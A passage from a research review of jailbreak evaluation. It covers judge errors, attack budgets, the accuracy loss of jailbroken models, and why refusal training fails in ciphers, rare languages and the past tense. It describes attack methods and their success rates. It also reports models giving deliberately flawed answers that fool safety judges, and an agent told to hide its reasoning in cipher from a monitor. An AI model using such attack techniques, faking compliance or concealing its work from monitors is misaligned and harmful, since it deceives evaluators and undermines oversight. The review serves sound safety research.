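First model: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

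Second model: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

A reader would conclude that the second model was much easier to jailbreak, when the judge was simply quicker to call its responses harmful. Reporting that the judge was 80% accurate on both models would not reveal the problem. If researchers know the two error rates for each model, they can rearrange the formula and recover the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

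For the first model, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5. The correction requires human labels for responses from every model and attack compared, and papers rarely provide them.

Judges make more mistakes on some models and attacks than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models. Comparisons between attacks can be skewed too, because attacks that add garbled text may cause a model to produce nonsense that some judges count as harmful.

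False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of at least one false positive in K attempts as 1 − (1 − f)^K, where f is the fraction of failed responses that the judge wrongly accepts. This assumes the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge with a false positive rate of only 2% would report a success on 64% of requests after 50 attempts, even if the model had refused every time. In practice, a judge may repeat the same correct verdict on similar refusals, so the true figure could be lower.

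### How much of a difference is noise

Small test sets and software details add further uncertainty, which Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues tried to measure in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025). If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the measured rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many papers use even fewer requests, and some use their own subset of a standard collection without explaining how it was chosen. Comparing a new attack with an old one then requires running the old one again.

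Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B using several reasonable software setups, which differed in details such as conversation formatting and numerical precision. GCG's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. In a test on Llama 2, mishandling a space at the start of the response cut the rate from 91% to 63%. A researcher could easily make that mistake when running someone else's attack as a baseline, and would then overestimate how much a new attack improves on it.

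They also compared two common judges, HarmBench's classifier and a small trained version of StrongREJECT, on more than five million responses. The success rates calculated with the two judges differed by as much as 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models.

One example from Beyer and colleagues is an OpenAI paper that tested its o1 model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated the results from the paper's chart. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. When people graded the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, a gap that would occur by chance about 38% of the time. Beyer and colleagues add that the OpenAI paper's overall conclusions still hold because it also used larger internal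 tests.

They accept that small tests can be useful. It does not take thousands of requests to show that an attack works if it raises the success rate from 5% to 90%, and small tests let university groups try more ideas. They also acknowledge that other fields, such as image generation, advanced quickly despite flawed measurements.

### One setting among many

Most attacks have settings that researchers must choose, such as the number of rounds or the style of persuasion. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) object to papers that report results for only one combination of settings. They tested PAIR with three styles of persuasion and up to three rounds of revision. They also tested 36 combinations of settings for an attack that teaches the model a made-up cipher. Each test used 100 requests from HarmBench.

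| Attack and model | Combinations tested | Average success rate | Best combination | Requests on which any combination succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Cipher, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Cipher, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Cipher, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The best combination missed between 18 and 33 percentage points' worth of requests that another combination could unlock. It was also far from typical. Maple and colleagues measure this as

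(best rate − average rate) / best rate,

which is 0 if every combination works equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. For the cipher attack on Mistral-7B it was 0.80, so a paper that reported 81% would be giving a figure five times the average.

Maple and colleagues consider the objection that papers should report the best result, since a competent attacker would use the best settings. They agree that this result is worth reporting, but reply that a real attacker can also try several settings on each request.

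The last column of the table has the same weakness as the best of 392 responses, however. It gives the attacker up to 36 chances, while the best combination gets one. Maple and colleagues conclude that the different styles of PAIR prompt complement one another because they succeed on different requests. On Mistral-7B, the three styles succeeded 53%, 55% and 69% of the time after three rounds. If their successes were unrelated, at least one style would work on

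1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 ≈ 93%

of requests, which is slightly more than the 88% they observed. The styles therefore overlapped a little more than chance would predict. Repeating the best style three times would show how much of the gain came from variety and how much from extra attempts. The experiments also covered only two attacks on small open models. For a defender the gap matters either way, because those requests remain vulnerable, but it is not good evidence that each variant exploits a different fault.

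### Counting an attacker's effort

One attempt by GCG takes far more computation than filling in a fixed prompt, so attacks given the same number of attempts may not involve the same effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing attacks by the computation they use. In its example, one model complies with a harmful request immediately, while another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If the test allows ten attempts, the attack's success rate is 100% on both models, although the second took ten times the effort.

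Cryptographers have long described a system's security by its "work factor", the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations in every part of an attack, including those run by the target, the judge and any model that rewrites the prompt. They then plot the success rate against the total. One summary of the curve is the average computation per request at which the attack first reaches a 50% success rate.

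On Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, GCG succeeded 73% of the time within ten steps and a set of fixed prompts succeeded 94% of the time. The difference in computation was much larger. To reach a 50% success rate, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request, more than 17 times the roughly 23 trillion that the fixed prompts needed. Testing only GCG would also have overstated how much protection a larger model offered. Moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the test to the 7B version multiplied the computation needed by 20 for GCG but by only 2.8 for the fixed prompts.

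The amount of effort an attacker puts in can also change which model looks safer. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a Qwen3 model with a version that had received extra safety training. Against the PAIR attack, the original was harder to jailbreak when the attacker used little computation, but the safety-trained version was harder when the attacker used more. Two papers could therefore test the same attack on the same two models with different computation limits and correctly report opposite rankings.

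Computation is still an incomplete measure of effort, because it leaves out the time people spent writing the fixed prompts and the risk that a company will notice hundreds of similar requests and close the account. The differences in computation may also be too small to deter anybody. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on 200 requests in three to ten hours on one graphics card, or one to three minutes per request. But they ran only ten steps of GCG, where other researchers commonly run hundreds, and tested no model larger than eight billion parameters. Beyer and colleagues would accept several measures of effort, including time, money and number of queries, as long as researchers hold either effort or success rate constant when they compare attacks.

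### What papers should report

These researchers broadly agree that a paper claiming one attack or model is better than another should say exactly what counts as a success and how many responses each request gets, and should give competing attacks the same budget. Nguyen and colleagues, who reversed a ranking by changing the number of responses, also call for this. The unchanged request, with no attack applied, should get that budget too.

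Researchers should use requests that the target model's developer would want it to refuse, and should use a whole published collection where they can. Beyer and colleagues ask for confidence intervals and for a person to check about 100 of the judge's decisions whenever an attack or defence is new. Chouldechova and colleagues want the judge's error rates for each model and each attack. Mu likewise recommends looking beyond a judge's overall accuracy to the kinds of mistake it makes on more than one dataset.

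For an attack with adjustable settings, Maple and colleagues want papers to report the success rate for every combination tested and the share of requests on which at least one combination worked. Researchers have often already run these tests to choose a setting, so reporting the results takes little extra work. Ehghaghi and colleagues would also include a curve showing how success changes with the amount of computation. Keeping the individual responses and verdicts matters too, because other researchers usually cannot correct an unfair comparison from the averages alone.

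Shared software such as Jailbreak Foundry makes some of these rules easier to follow, but it does not make the number of attempts or the judge's error rates the same across papers.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply their conditions only to papers that compare success rates, not to papers that use an example to show that a flaw exists.

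## Whether jailbroken models give worse answers

Even a fair comparison of success rates shows only how often an attack gets an answer. That answer may be much worse than the ones the model gives to questions it wouldn't refuse. Dangerous answers are hard to check, so researchers measure the loss of quality indirectly, using models that don't refuse or questions with known answers. Their estimates range from almost no loss to more than 90% of the model's accuracy.

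### Separating ability from willingness

Souly and colleagues, who wrote the StrongREJECT scoring guide, suspected in 2024 that jailbreaks were making models less capable. They ran two experiments in which a jailbreak could not affect the model's willingness to answer. With an ordinary model, a vague answer to a jailbroken request might mean that the model was still partly refusing or that the jailbreak had confused it.

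In one experiment, they applied 37 jailbreaks to their 313 forbidden requests and sent the results to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B whose developers had trained away its safeguards. Dolphin answers such requests without a jailbreak, so if its score fell under a particular jailbreak, that jailbreak must have made the request harder to understand or answer.

The other experiment tested an ordinary model, GPT-4o. Souly and colleagues used the same jailbreaks to rewrite 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The questions were harmless, so GPT-4o had no reason to refuse them in either form, and any drop in its score again had to come from reduced ability.

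The jailbreaks that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B refused least often tended to produce lower scores from Dolphin in one experiment and lower exam marks from GPT-4o in the other.

Souly and colleagues counted refusals by keyword matching, which may have exaggerated this pattern. An attack that made a model produce nonsense would have resulted in few counted refusals and lower exam scores. The exam also had only 171 questions, so the margin of error on a single score can be as large as 7.5 percentage points. The experiments are good evidence that many jailbreaks reduce a model's ability, but weaker evidence that attacks must lower the quality of answers to get past refusals.

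### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues wanted a measure that needed no judge and showed how well each model could answer before it learned to refuse. They made models refuse 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from the WMDP test, 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and harder competition problems from the MATH collection.

For some tests, the researchers added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, telling the model not to answer questions on the subject being tested. For others, they fine-tuned the model on examples of refusals. Before any attack, Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 99% of the grade-school math problems with the system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning. Learning to refuse didn't damage the models' other abilities. A smaller Llama model that had learned to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on humanities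 and social science questions, compared with 83.6% before.

Both methods produce artificial refusals, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested a model's own safety training. They had GPT-4o rewrite the grade-school problems to involve bombs, drug trafficking and similar subjects without changing the arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the resulting problems, which they called EvilMath.

The rewriting might have made the problems harder or left out a necessary detail. As a control, Nikolić and colleagues rewrote them again with unicorns, magical potions and other harmless subjects that rarely appear in mathematics problems. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the target model had solved the harmless version. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original problems but only 52.0% of the harmless rewritten ones, so without the control the researchers could have attributed errors caused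 by the rewriting to the jailbreaks.

They then tried eight attacks. The two simplest were baselines that directly reversed the artificial refusals, one by adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt and the other by fine-tuning the model on ordinary questions and answers. The other six were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, MultiJail and many-shot jailbreaking with up to 200 examples. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of rewriting at once, and MultiJail translated the question into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili.

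Nikolić and colleagues define the jailbreak tax as

(base accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / base accuracy.

Base accuracy is the share of questions the model answered correctly before the researchers made it refuse. Jailbroken accuracy is the share of its answers under attack that were correct, not counting refusals. For example, Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems. If it solves 8.5% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the tax is (93.9 − 8.5)/93.9, or about 91%.

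PAIR had a tax of that size on this model. The highest tax in any test was 92%, also in mathematics. The contrary system prompt did not reduce the model's accuracy, and fine-tuning and many-shot jailbreaking reduced it only a little, so making the model refuse had not itself caused the losses.

An attack's success rate gave little indication of its jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken. GCG and TAP got past refusals about equally often on the grade-school problems but had very different taxes. The same was true of fine-tuning and PAIR on the biology questions. A many-shot attack could preserve accuracy and still be a poor way to get answers, since it succeeded less than 20% of the time on the biology questions when the system prompt told the model to refuse.

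Small gains in success rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose a model would normally answer 90% of a set of questions correctly. An older attack that succeeds 80% of the time with no tax gets correct answers to 72% of them. A new attack succeeds 85% of the time, but a tax of 30% lowers accuracy on the answered questions to 63%, so it gets correct answers to only about 54% of the set. A paper on the new attack could report a five-point gain, the kind of improvement that Rando finds uninformative, even though an attacker would get fewer correct answers.

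Most attacks reduced Llama 3.1's accuracy by a similar proportion whether the model had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. Harder problems didn't consistently lead to larger losses either. On the most difficult competition problems, PAIR removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy and TAP more than 40%, but both reduced it even more on grade-school arithmetic.

The accuracy losses were smaller on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only model in the study that refused because of its own safety training. PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99% of the EvilMath problems, and no attack reduced its accuracy by more than 26%. One problem was to calculate how much more cargo one worker earned than another after 20 shipments and several raises. The model correctly answered 20 kilograms in the harmless version, but refused when the cargo was drugs. Under a many-shot jailbreak, it misapplied the raises and arrived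 at 7 kilograms, in a detailed solution that someone who couldn't do the arithmetic would have had no reason to doubt.

The formula can misstate the tax when attacks seldom succeed, because it compares accuracy on all the questions with accuracy on only those the model answered under attack, and the two sets may not be equally hard. If attacks succeed mostly on easy questions, the tax will look too low.

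PAIR's result appears to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that it was one of the few really effective attacks, but the two studies measured different things. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers. A request for a general explanation can be reworded a good deal and still get such an answer, but changing one number in a word problem makes it a different problem. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the rewriting model in TAP, and in a second version of PAIR, to change only the question's context. TAP's tax was still among the highest on the grade-school problems, so altered questions probably don't explain the whole loss. Another likely reason is that PAIR keeps revising its prompt until a judge decides the target has complied, without selecting for correct answers.

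### Smaller losses on stronger models

In May 2026, four researchers at Anthropic reported much smaller losses in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. They ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, both normally and with maximum thinking before it answers, for a total of six configurations.

Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme had submitted 15 of the 28 jailbreaks, and expert testers of the company's safeguards, including government institutes in Britain and the United States, had developed another five. The other eight were already public. Nineteen of the 28 hide the question in a cipher, and the others use methods such as role-play, planted instructions and automatically generated text.

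Zhu and colleagues applied these jailbreaks to harmless science questions, as Souly and colleagues had done with exam questions. They used five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology because many of the jailbreaks targeted safeguards against biological weapons. They asked every question in ten ways, such as requesting an immediate answer, asking the model to criticise its own reasoning, or telling it to decode the text first. For each test, they kept the best of the ten scores for each jailbreak and for the baseline without a jailbreak. They then calculated the loss in the same way as the jailbreak tax.

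The average loss fell from 33.1% on Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, to 7.7% on Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. The accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report give these losses for each test, averaged over all 28 jailbreaks:

| Model | WMDP biology | ProtocolQA | Virology test | Cloning test | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 39% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 18% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 24.3% |
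| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% | 21% | 27% | 24% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 18% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 4% | 12% | 17% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 6% | 7.7% |

The cloning test accounts for most of the remaining loss on the strongest configuration. Without it, the average would be about 3.5%. The percentage loss on that test can also be misleading. With maximum thinking, Opus 4.6's score under jailbreaks rose from 62.7% to 73.2%, but its score without them rose more, from 75.8% to 97.0%, so the percentage loss increased even though the jailbroken answers had improved. The scores are also consistent with a test of only 33 questions, in which case a single question could change the baseline by three points.

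For someone worried about misuse, how capable a jailbroken model remains may matter more than how much accuracy it loses. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored 87.3% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.2%.

Much of the difference between models came from their ability to decode ciphers. Zhu and colleagues examined responses from three of the models and found that a model usually answered well when it could decode the jailbreak. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Haiku 4.5 also lost a substantial share of its accuracy under jailbreaks without a cipher, but these had little effect on most later models. Longer jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69 between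 added text and loss), but text that was merely unusual did not.

The average over 28 jailbreaks may still overstate how much worse the answers are for a capable attacker, who can choose a jailbreak that does little damage. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text to place before a question, reduced the strongest configuration's accuracy by 2%. The added text is designed to fool the safeguard classifier that screens the conversation, and the question itself stays the same. Zhu and colleagues compared 135 pieces of text from one such search and found no sign that text more effective at fooling the classifier led to worse answers. They therefore recommend that a safety case, a developer's argument that a model is safe enough to release, not rely on jailbreaks making the model much less capable.

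### Reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that required reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test needed by comparing the models' best scores with their scores when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on the WMDP questions, which mostly test recall, but 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over the six configurations, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

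The pattern was clear for the three most capable models but absent for Haiku 4.5, whose scores fell sharply on every test, probably because it often failed to decode the question. Zhu and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because there were only five tests, which also differ in subject and length. They say that following a complicated jailbreak may use some of the capacity a model needs for a long chain of reasoning, where one mistake can spoil every later step, but they did not test this.

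Zhu and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that the jailbreak tax was no higher on harder mathematics. They compared reasoning with recall, while Nikolić and colleagues compared easy and hard reasoning problems.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 open-ended biology research tasks that required using tools and delegating work to other copies of the model. They used a version trained to be helpful without refusing, so, like Dolphin, it didn't need a jailbreak to answer. Its average score without one was 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score to about 35% on average, a relative loss of 40%, compared with losses of 8% to 15% for the same model on the multiple-choice tests. The losses on the research tasks ranged from 1.7% for one simple cipher to 75.6% for a method that relies on a pattern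 of examples.

Part of this loss came from the effort to hide the agent's work. When Zhu and colleagues first applied the ciphers, the agent decoded its instructions once and then did everything else in plain text, which a monitor could have read. They therefore told it to keep its reasoning and its messages to other copies in cipher throughout, but it still left roughly a quarter to three-quarters of its turns in readable text, depending on the cipher. The 40% figure thus combines the loss from the jailbreak with the loss from attempting a long task in cipher, and a real attacker might have found a method that reduced performance less. There were also only 30 tasks for each jailbreak.

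More worryingly, an earlier benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, AgentHarm (2024), found that jailbroken models lost little ability, although Nikolić and colleagues point out that it tried only one jailbreak and used a language model to grade some of the work. How much ability an agent loses when jailbroken probably depends heavily on how much of its activity the attacker has to conceal.

### How far the two studies conflict

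Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was no smaller for larger models, while Zhu and colleagues found that it was much smaller for more capable ones. But the models in the two studies barely overlap in ability. On the WMDP biology questions, the largest Llama model scored 82.8% without a jailbreak, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, scored 82.2%. The tax could stay roughly constant up to about that level and fall beyond it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's smaller losses in the earlier study fit this explanation, though it answered different mathematics problems from the Llama models.

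The choice of jailbreaks matters at least as much. Zhu and colleagues used only attacks that insert the question into a fixed template, sometimes after encoding it. A model that can decode the question still gets all the original information. The 28 jailbreaks did not include PAIR and TAP, which reduced accuracy the most in the earlier study, so these results don't show whether Opus 4.6 would lose 80% of its accuracy under PAIR or almost none.

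The later study tried ten ways of asking and kept the best, which makes it more realistic in one respect, since a determined attacker would also experiment. No single way was best more than about 20% of the time, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that using only one would have lowered most jailbroken scores by several points. But they chose the best after marking the answers, which an attacker without an answer sheet could not do.

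The multiple-choice format also limits how large a loss can be. A model that guessed on every four-option question would still get about 25% right. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored 89.9% on the WMDP questions, so a drop to 25% would be a loss of (89.9 − 25)/89.9, or 72%. The 92% loss in the earlier study came from mathematics problems that required the model to supply a number.

In five of the ten ways of asking, Zhu and colleagues also sent the answer options in plain text after the model had responded to the jailbroken question. A model that had only partly decoded the question could use the options to work out what the question was about. Someone seeking forbidden instructions would have no answer options to send, so the tests may make jailbroken models look somewhat more useful than they are.

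These differences make it unsafe to treat 92% and 7.7% as estimates of the same quantity. But both studies found that some attacks barely worsen a model's answers. Nikolić and colleagues found this with fine-tuning and many-shot jailbreaking on models from 2024, and Zhu and colleagues found it with a wider range of attacks on models from 2025 and 2026. Since attackers can choose their method, developers get little protection from the fact that clumsy attacks produce worse answers. That fact is a better reason to doubt papers that report only how often an attack succeeded.

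Neither study shows whether its results on harmless questions also hold for dangerous ones. Zhu and colleagues assume that a jailbreak that preserves accuracy on ordinary biology questions would also preserve it on a request for help with a weapon. They also tested only one company's models. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers could help by giving researchers versions of their models without safety training, and harmful tasks that people can mark reliably, such as those in computer security.

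### Invented and deliberately flawed answers

A jailbroken answer can also be useless because the model lacks the knowledge. The jailbreak tax doesn't measure this, since it compares the model's jailbroken performance with its normal performance. If a model would invent the details of a dangerous procedure with or without a jailbreak, its answer is wrong but the tax is zero.

An early study, *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024), concluded that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, meaning fluent text with invented content. It proposed checking whether an answer was accurate, workable and relevant to the request, as well as whether its language was toxic.

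Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, went further by testing models without jailbreaks. They asked questions that required detailed knowledge of crime, and separately tested how well the models could plan harmful tasks and judge harmful text. The models' success rates under jailbreaks did not match their knowledge of crime. Models acting as judges also tended to rely on toxic-sounding language. Yan and colleagues warn of a "hallucination loop", in which one model makes up criminal-sounding content and another marks it as a successful attack.

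This helps explain how jailbreaks can have a high success rate but pose little danger, though it offers little reassurance about later models. Invented answers result from missing knowledge, and the Claude models with the most knowledge also lost the least accuracy when jailbroken.

A model may also know the right answer and deliberately give a wrong one. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors. To find out which models preferred to do this, they told more than 80 models that it was impossible to be honest, helpful and harmless all at once. Each model could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a fake answer, and many leading models chose to pretend.

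The preference for fake answers varied unpredictably, even among models from the same company. Grok 3 rarely chose one, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often did. Panfilov and colleagues examined the models' training, use of reasoning and general tendency to lie, but none of these explained the differences. More capable models were better at faking answers, though not clearly more inclined to do so.

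In another test, Panfilov and colleagues instructed models to write flawed answers and gave the results to a range of automated judges. The answers fooled all the judges, including one using StrongREJECT's scoring guide, and those from more capable models fooled them more often. Wu and colleagues later found the same weakness in their test of deliberately wrong answers. A benchmark could therefore show attacks succeeding more often on newer models partly because those models write more convincing flawed answers.

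Fake answers can also mislead an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues ran a version of GCG against a model instructed to give fake answers. The search found prompts that succeeded according to a commonly used judge, but by the researchers' own measure 96% of the responses were fake. They warn that relying on fake answers as a defence could give developers a false sense of security, and that the model might also start lying about harmless subjects.

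Deliberate errors complicate both estimates of the jailbreak tax. Some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistakes on problems about bombs and drugs could have been intentional, so the 26% loss may not be purely a loss of ability. Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions, which give a model no reason to sabotage its answer, so they could have missed a loss that appears only when the request is dangerous. How often models sabotage their answers in practice is unknown, because Panfilov and colleagues either offered models the option of faking or told them to fake.

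A model's internal activity can reveal whether the errors in an answer were deliberate, even when the text does not. Panfilov and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to recognise dishonesty. On three open models, it flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of the responses to ordinary requests. Outside researchers can't run such a probe on a closed model without the developer's cooperation, so they can't use it to check most of the published success rates for commercial chatbots.

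## What attacks showed about where safety training fails to generalise

Attack papers can help explain why refusal fails, while success rates and the quality of jailbroken answers only show how badly it can fail. In 2023 Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Some later attack papers tested or refined this explanation, but many only added examples.

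### Two ways for safety training to fail

Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use. An attack based on competing objectives makes refusal conflict with the other two, for example by adding harmless-looking instructions that the model would have to break to refuse. If the training to follow instructions has the stronger effect, the model answers. The conflict comes partly from the training itself, because a common method penalises a model for drifting too far from its pretrained behaviour while it learns to refuse.

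Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, a model may learn to read a computer encoding from internet text but never be trained to refuse harmful requests written in it. It then follows those requests as it would any other instruction.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. To check the first explanation, they changed the part of each attack meant to create the conflict. Telling GPT-4 to begin its answer with words that made a refusal unlikely worked on 22% of requests, while telling it to begin with a neutral greeting worked on 6%. Forbidding the usual language of refusal worked on 25%, and reversing those rules worked on none. These differences amount to only five and eight requests. Combined attacks gave stronger results, and the best one,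 which used both weaknesses, succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests and on 93% of another 317 that the researchers had not seen when they designed it.

Claude v1.3 resisted nearly all the role-play attacks and even refused a harmless request presented in the same way, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. But this protection was narrow, because at least one of the other attacks worked for each of the 32 requests.

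Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, which does not change with size. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a larger model understands more kinds of input. The attack using encoded requests worked on 34% of them with GPT-4 but on 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't read them. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter can't recognise harmful requests that only the model can read.

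The 2023 paper's evidence was indirect because the training of these closed models could not be inspected. Its two categories are also broad enough to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact, so an attack that fits one of them is weak evidence for the explanation. Stronger evidence would come from changing what the training covers and seeing whether the weakness disappears, or from measuring something the paper left open.

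### Rare languages

Wei and colleagues had already listed translation as a way to move a request outside safety training. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* tested this a few months later by translating 520 instructions into 12 languages. For 79% of the instructions, the attack worked in at least one of the four languages with little online text, compared with 22% for the four with a moderate amount and 11% for the four with a lot. Many of the successes later turned out to be useless answers, but the drop in success rate as online text increases still fits the idea that refusal is weakest where training data is scarce.

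The same experiment retested the encoding attack on a newer version of GPT-4, where it worked on one instruction in 520. The earlier test used different requests, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but OpenAI had apparently fixed the weakness to encoded requests without fixing the one involving languages.

The 2023 papers did not establish whether models fail to recognise a harmful request in a rare language or recognise it and answer anyway. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examined this in three open models and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in common languages and 43.9% in rare ones such as Khmer and Yoruba. They rarely refused harmless requests in either group of languages.

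Aziz and colleagues compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests in ten common languages, and used the difference to give new requests a harmfulness score. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, even where the model seldom refused. But scores in rare languages were lower overall, so harmful requests often scored too low for the model to refuse them. The researchers then set the threshold for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, and adjusted the models' activity during use. This widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5, without retraining.

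This refines the 2023 explanation by suggesting that recognition of harm can carry over to a new language even when refusal does not. That may not hold for every language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The paper counted any response that wasn't a refusal as compliance, including confused ones. In Bashkir and Tajik, harmful and harmless requests produced heavily overlapping activity inside the model. When Ivanova added the internal signal associated with refusal in English, the model still complied more than 40% of the time in both languages. Aziz and colleagues also accept that some languages may need new training.

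Safety training in more languages does help. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) compared training in widely used languages alone with training that also included others. After the narrower training, attacks on Qwen3-8B still succeeded 23.4% of the time on one multilingual test, and the broader training reduced this rate. For Gemma-2-9B, the narrower training was nearly enough on another test, where attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time. How well refusal carries over from one language to another therefore depends on the model.

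The gap also seems smaller in recent commercial models. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested agents in seven languages and found no clear differences for GPT-5.1, although Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English. The rarest languages in that test, Urdu and Telugu, have far more speakers and online text than Bashkir. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared six models in ten languages and found that the models were safer in common languages for plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. This makes sense if a complicated attack works only when the model can follow it.

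*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* repeated the translation test on newer commercial models. This is a useful check on developers' progress, but it only adds another example of a known weakness and doesn't further explain why refusal fails.

### The past tense

Most of the 2023 examples of mismatched generalisation used strange-looking text, such as codes or rare languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found a similar gap in plain English. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people had done such things in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. They repeated the test with the future tense.

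| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, second judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

GPT-4 judged the responses in every column except the second judge's, where Llama-3 70B applied JailbreakBench's instructions. Mu later found that JailbreakBench's judge wrongly counted many responses as successful jailbreaks, so even the lower figures may be too high. Repeated attempts don't explain the whole effect, because a single rewording worked on 57% of requests with GPT-4o.

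The future-tense rewordings also turned instructions into questions, so their results help to separate the effect of tense from that of the other changes. Every model in the table was less vulnerable to the future tense than to the past tense, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet most of the effect disappeared. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harmful requests about future or hypothetical events may be more common in safety training than those about past events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

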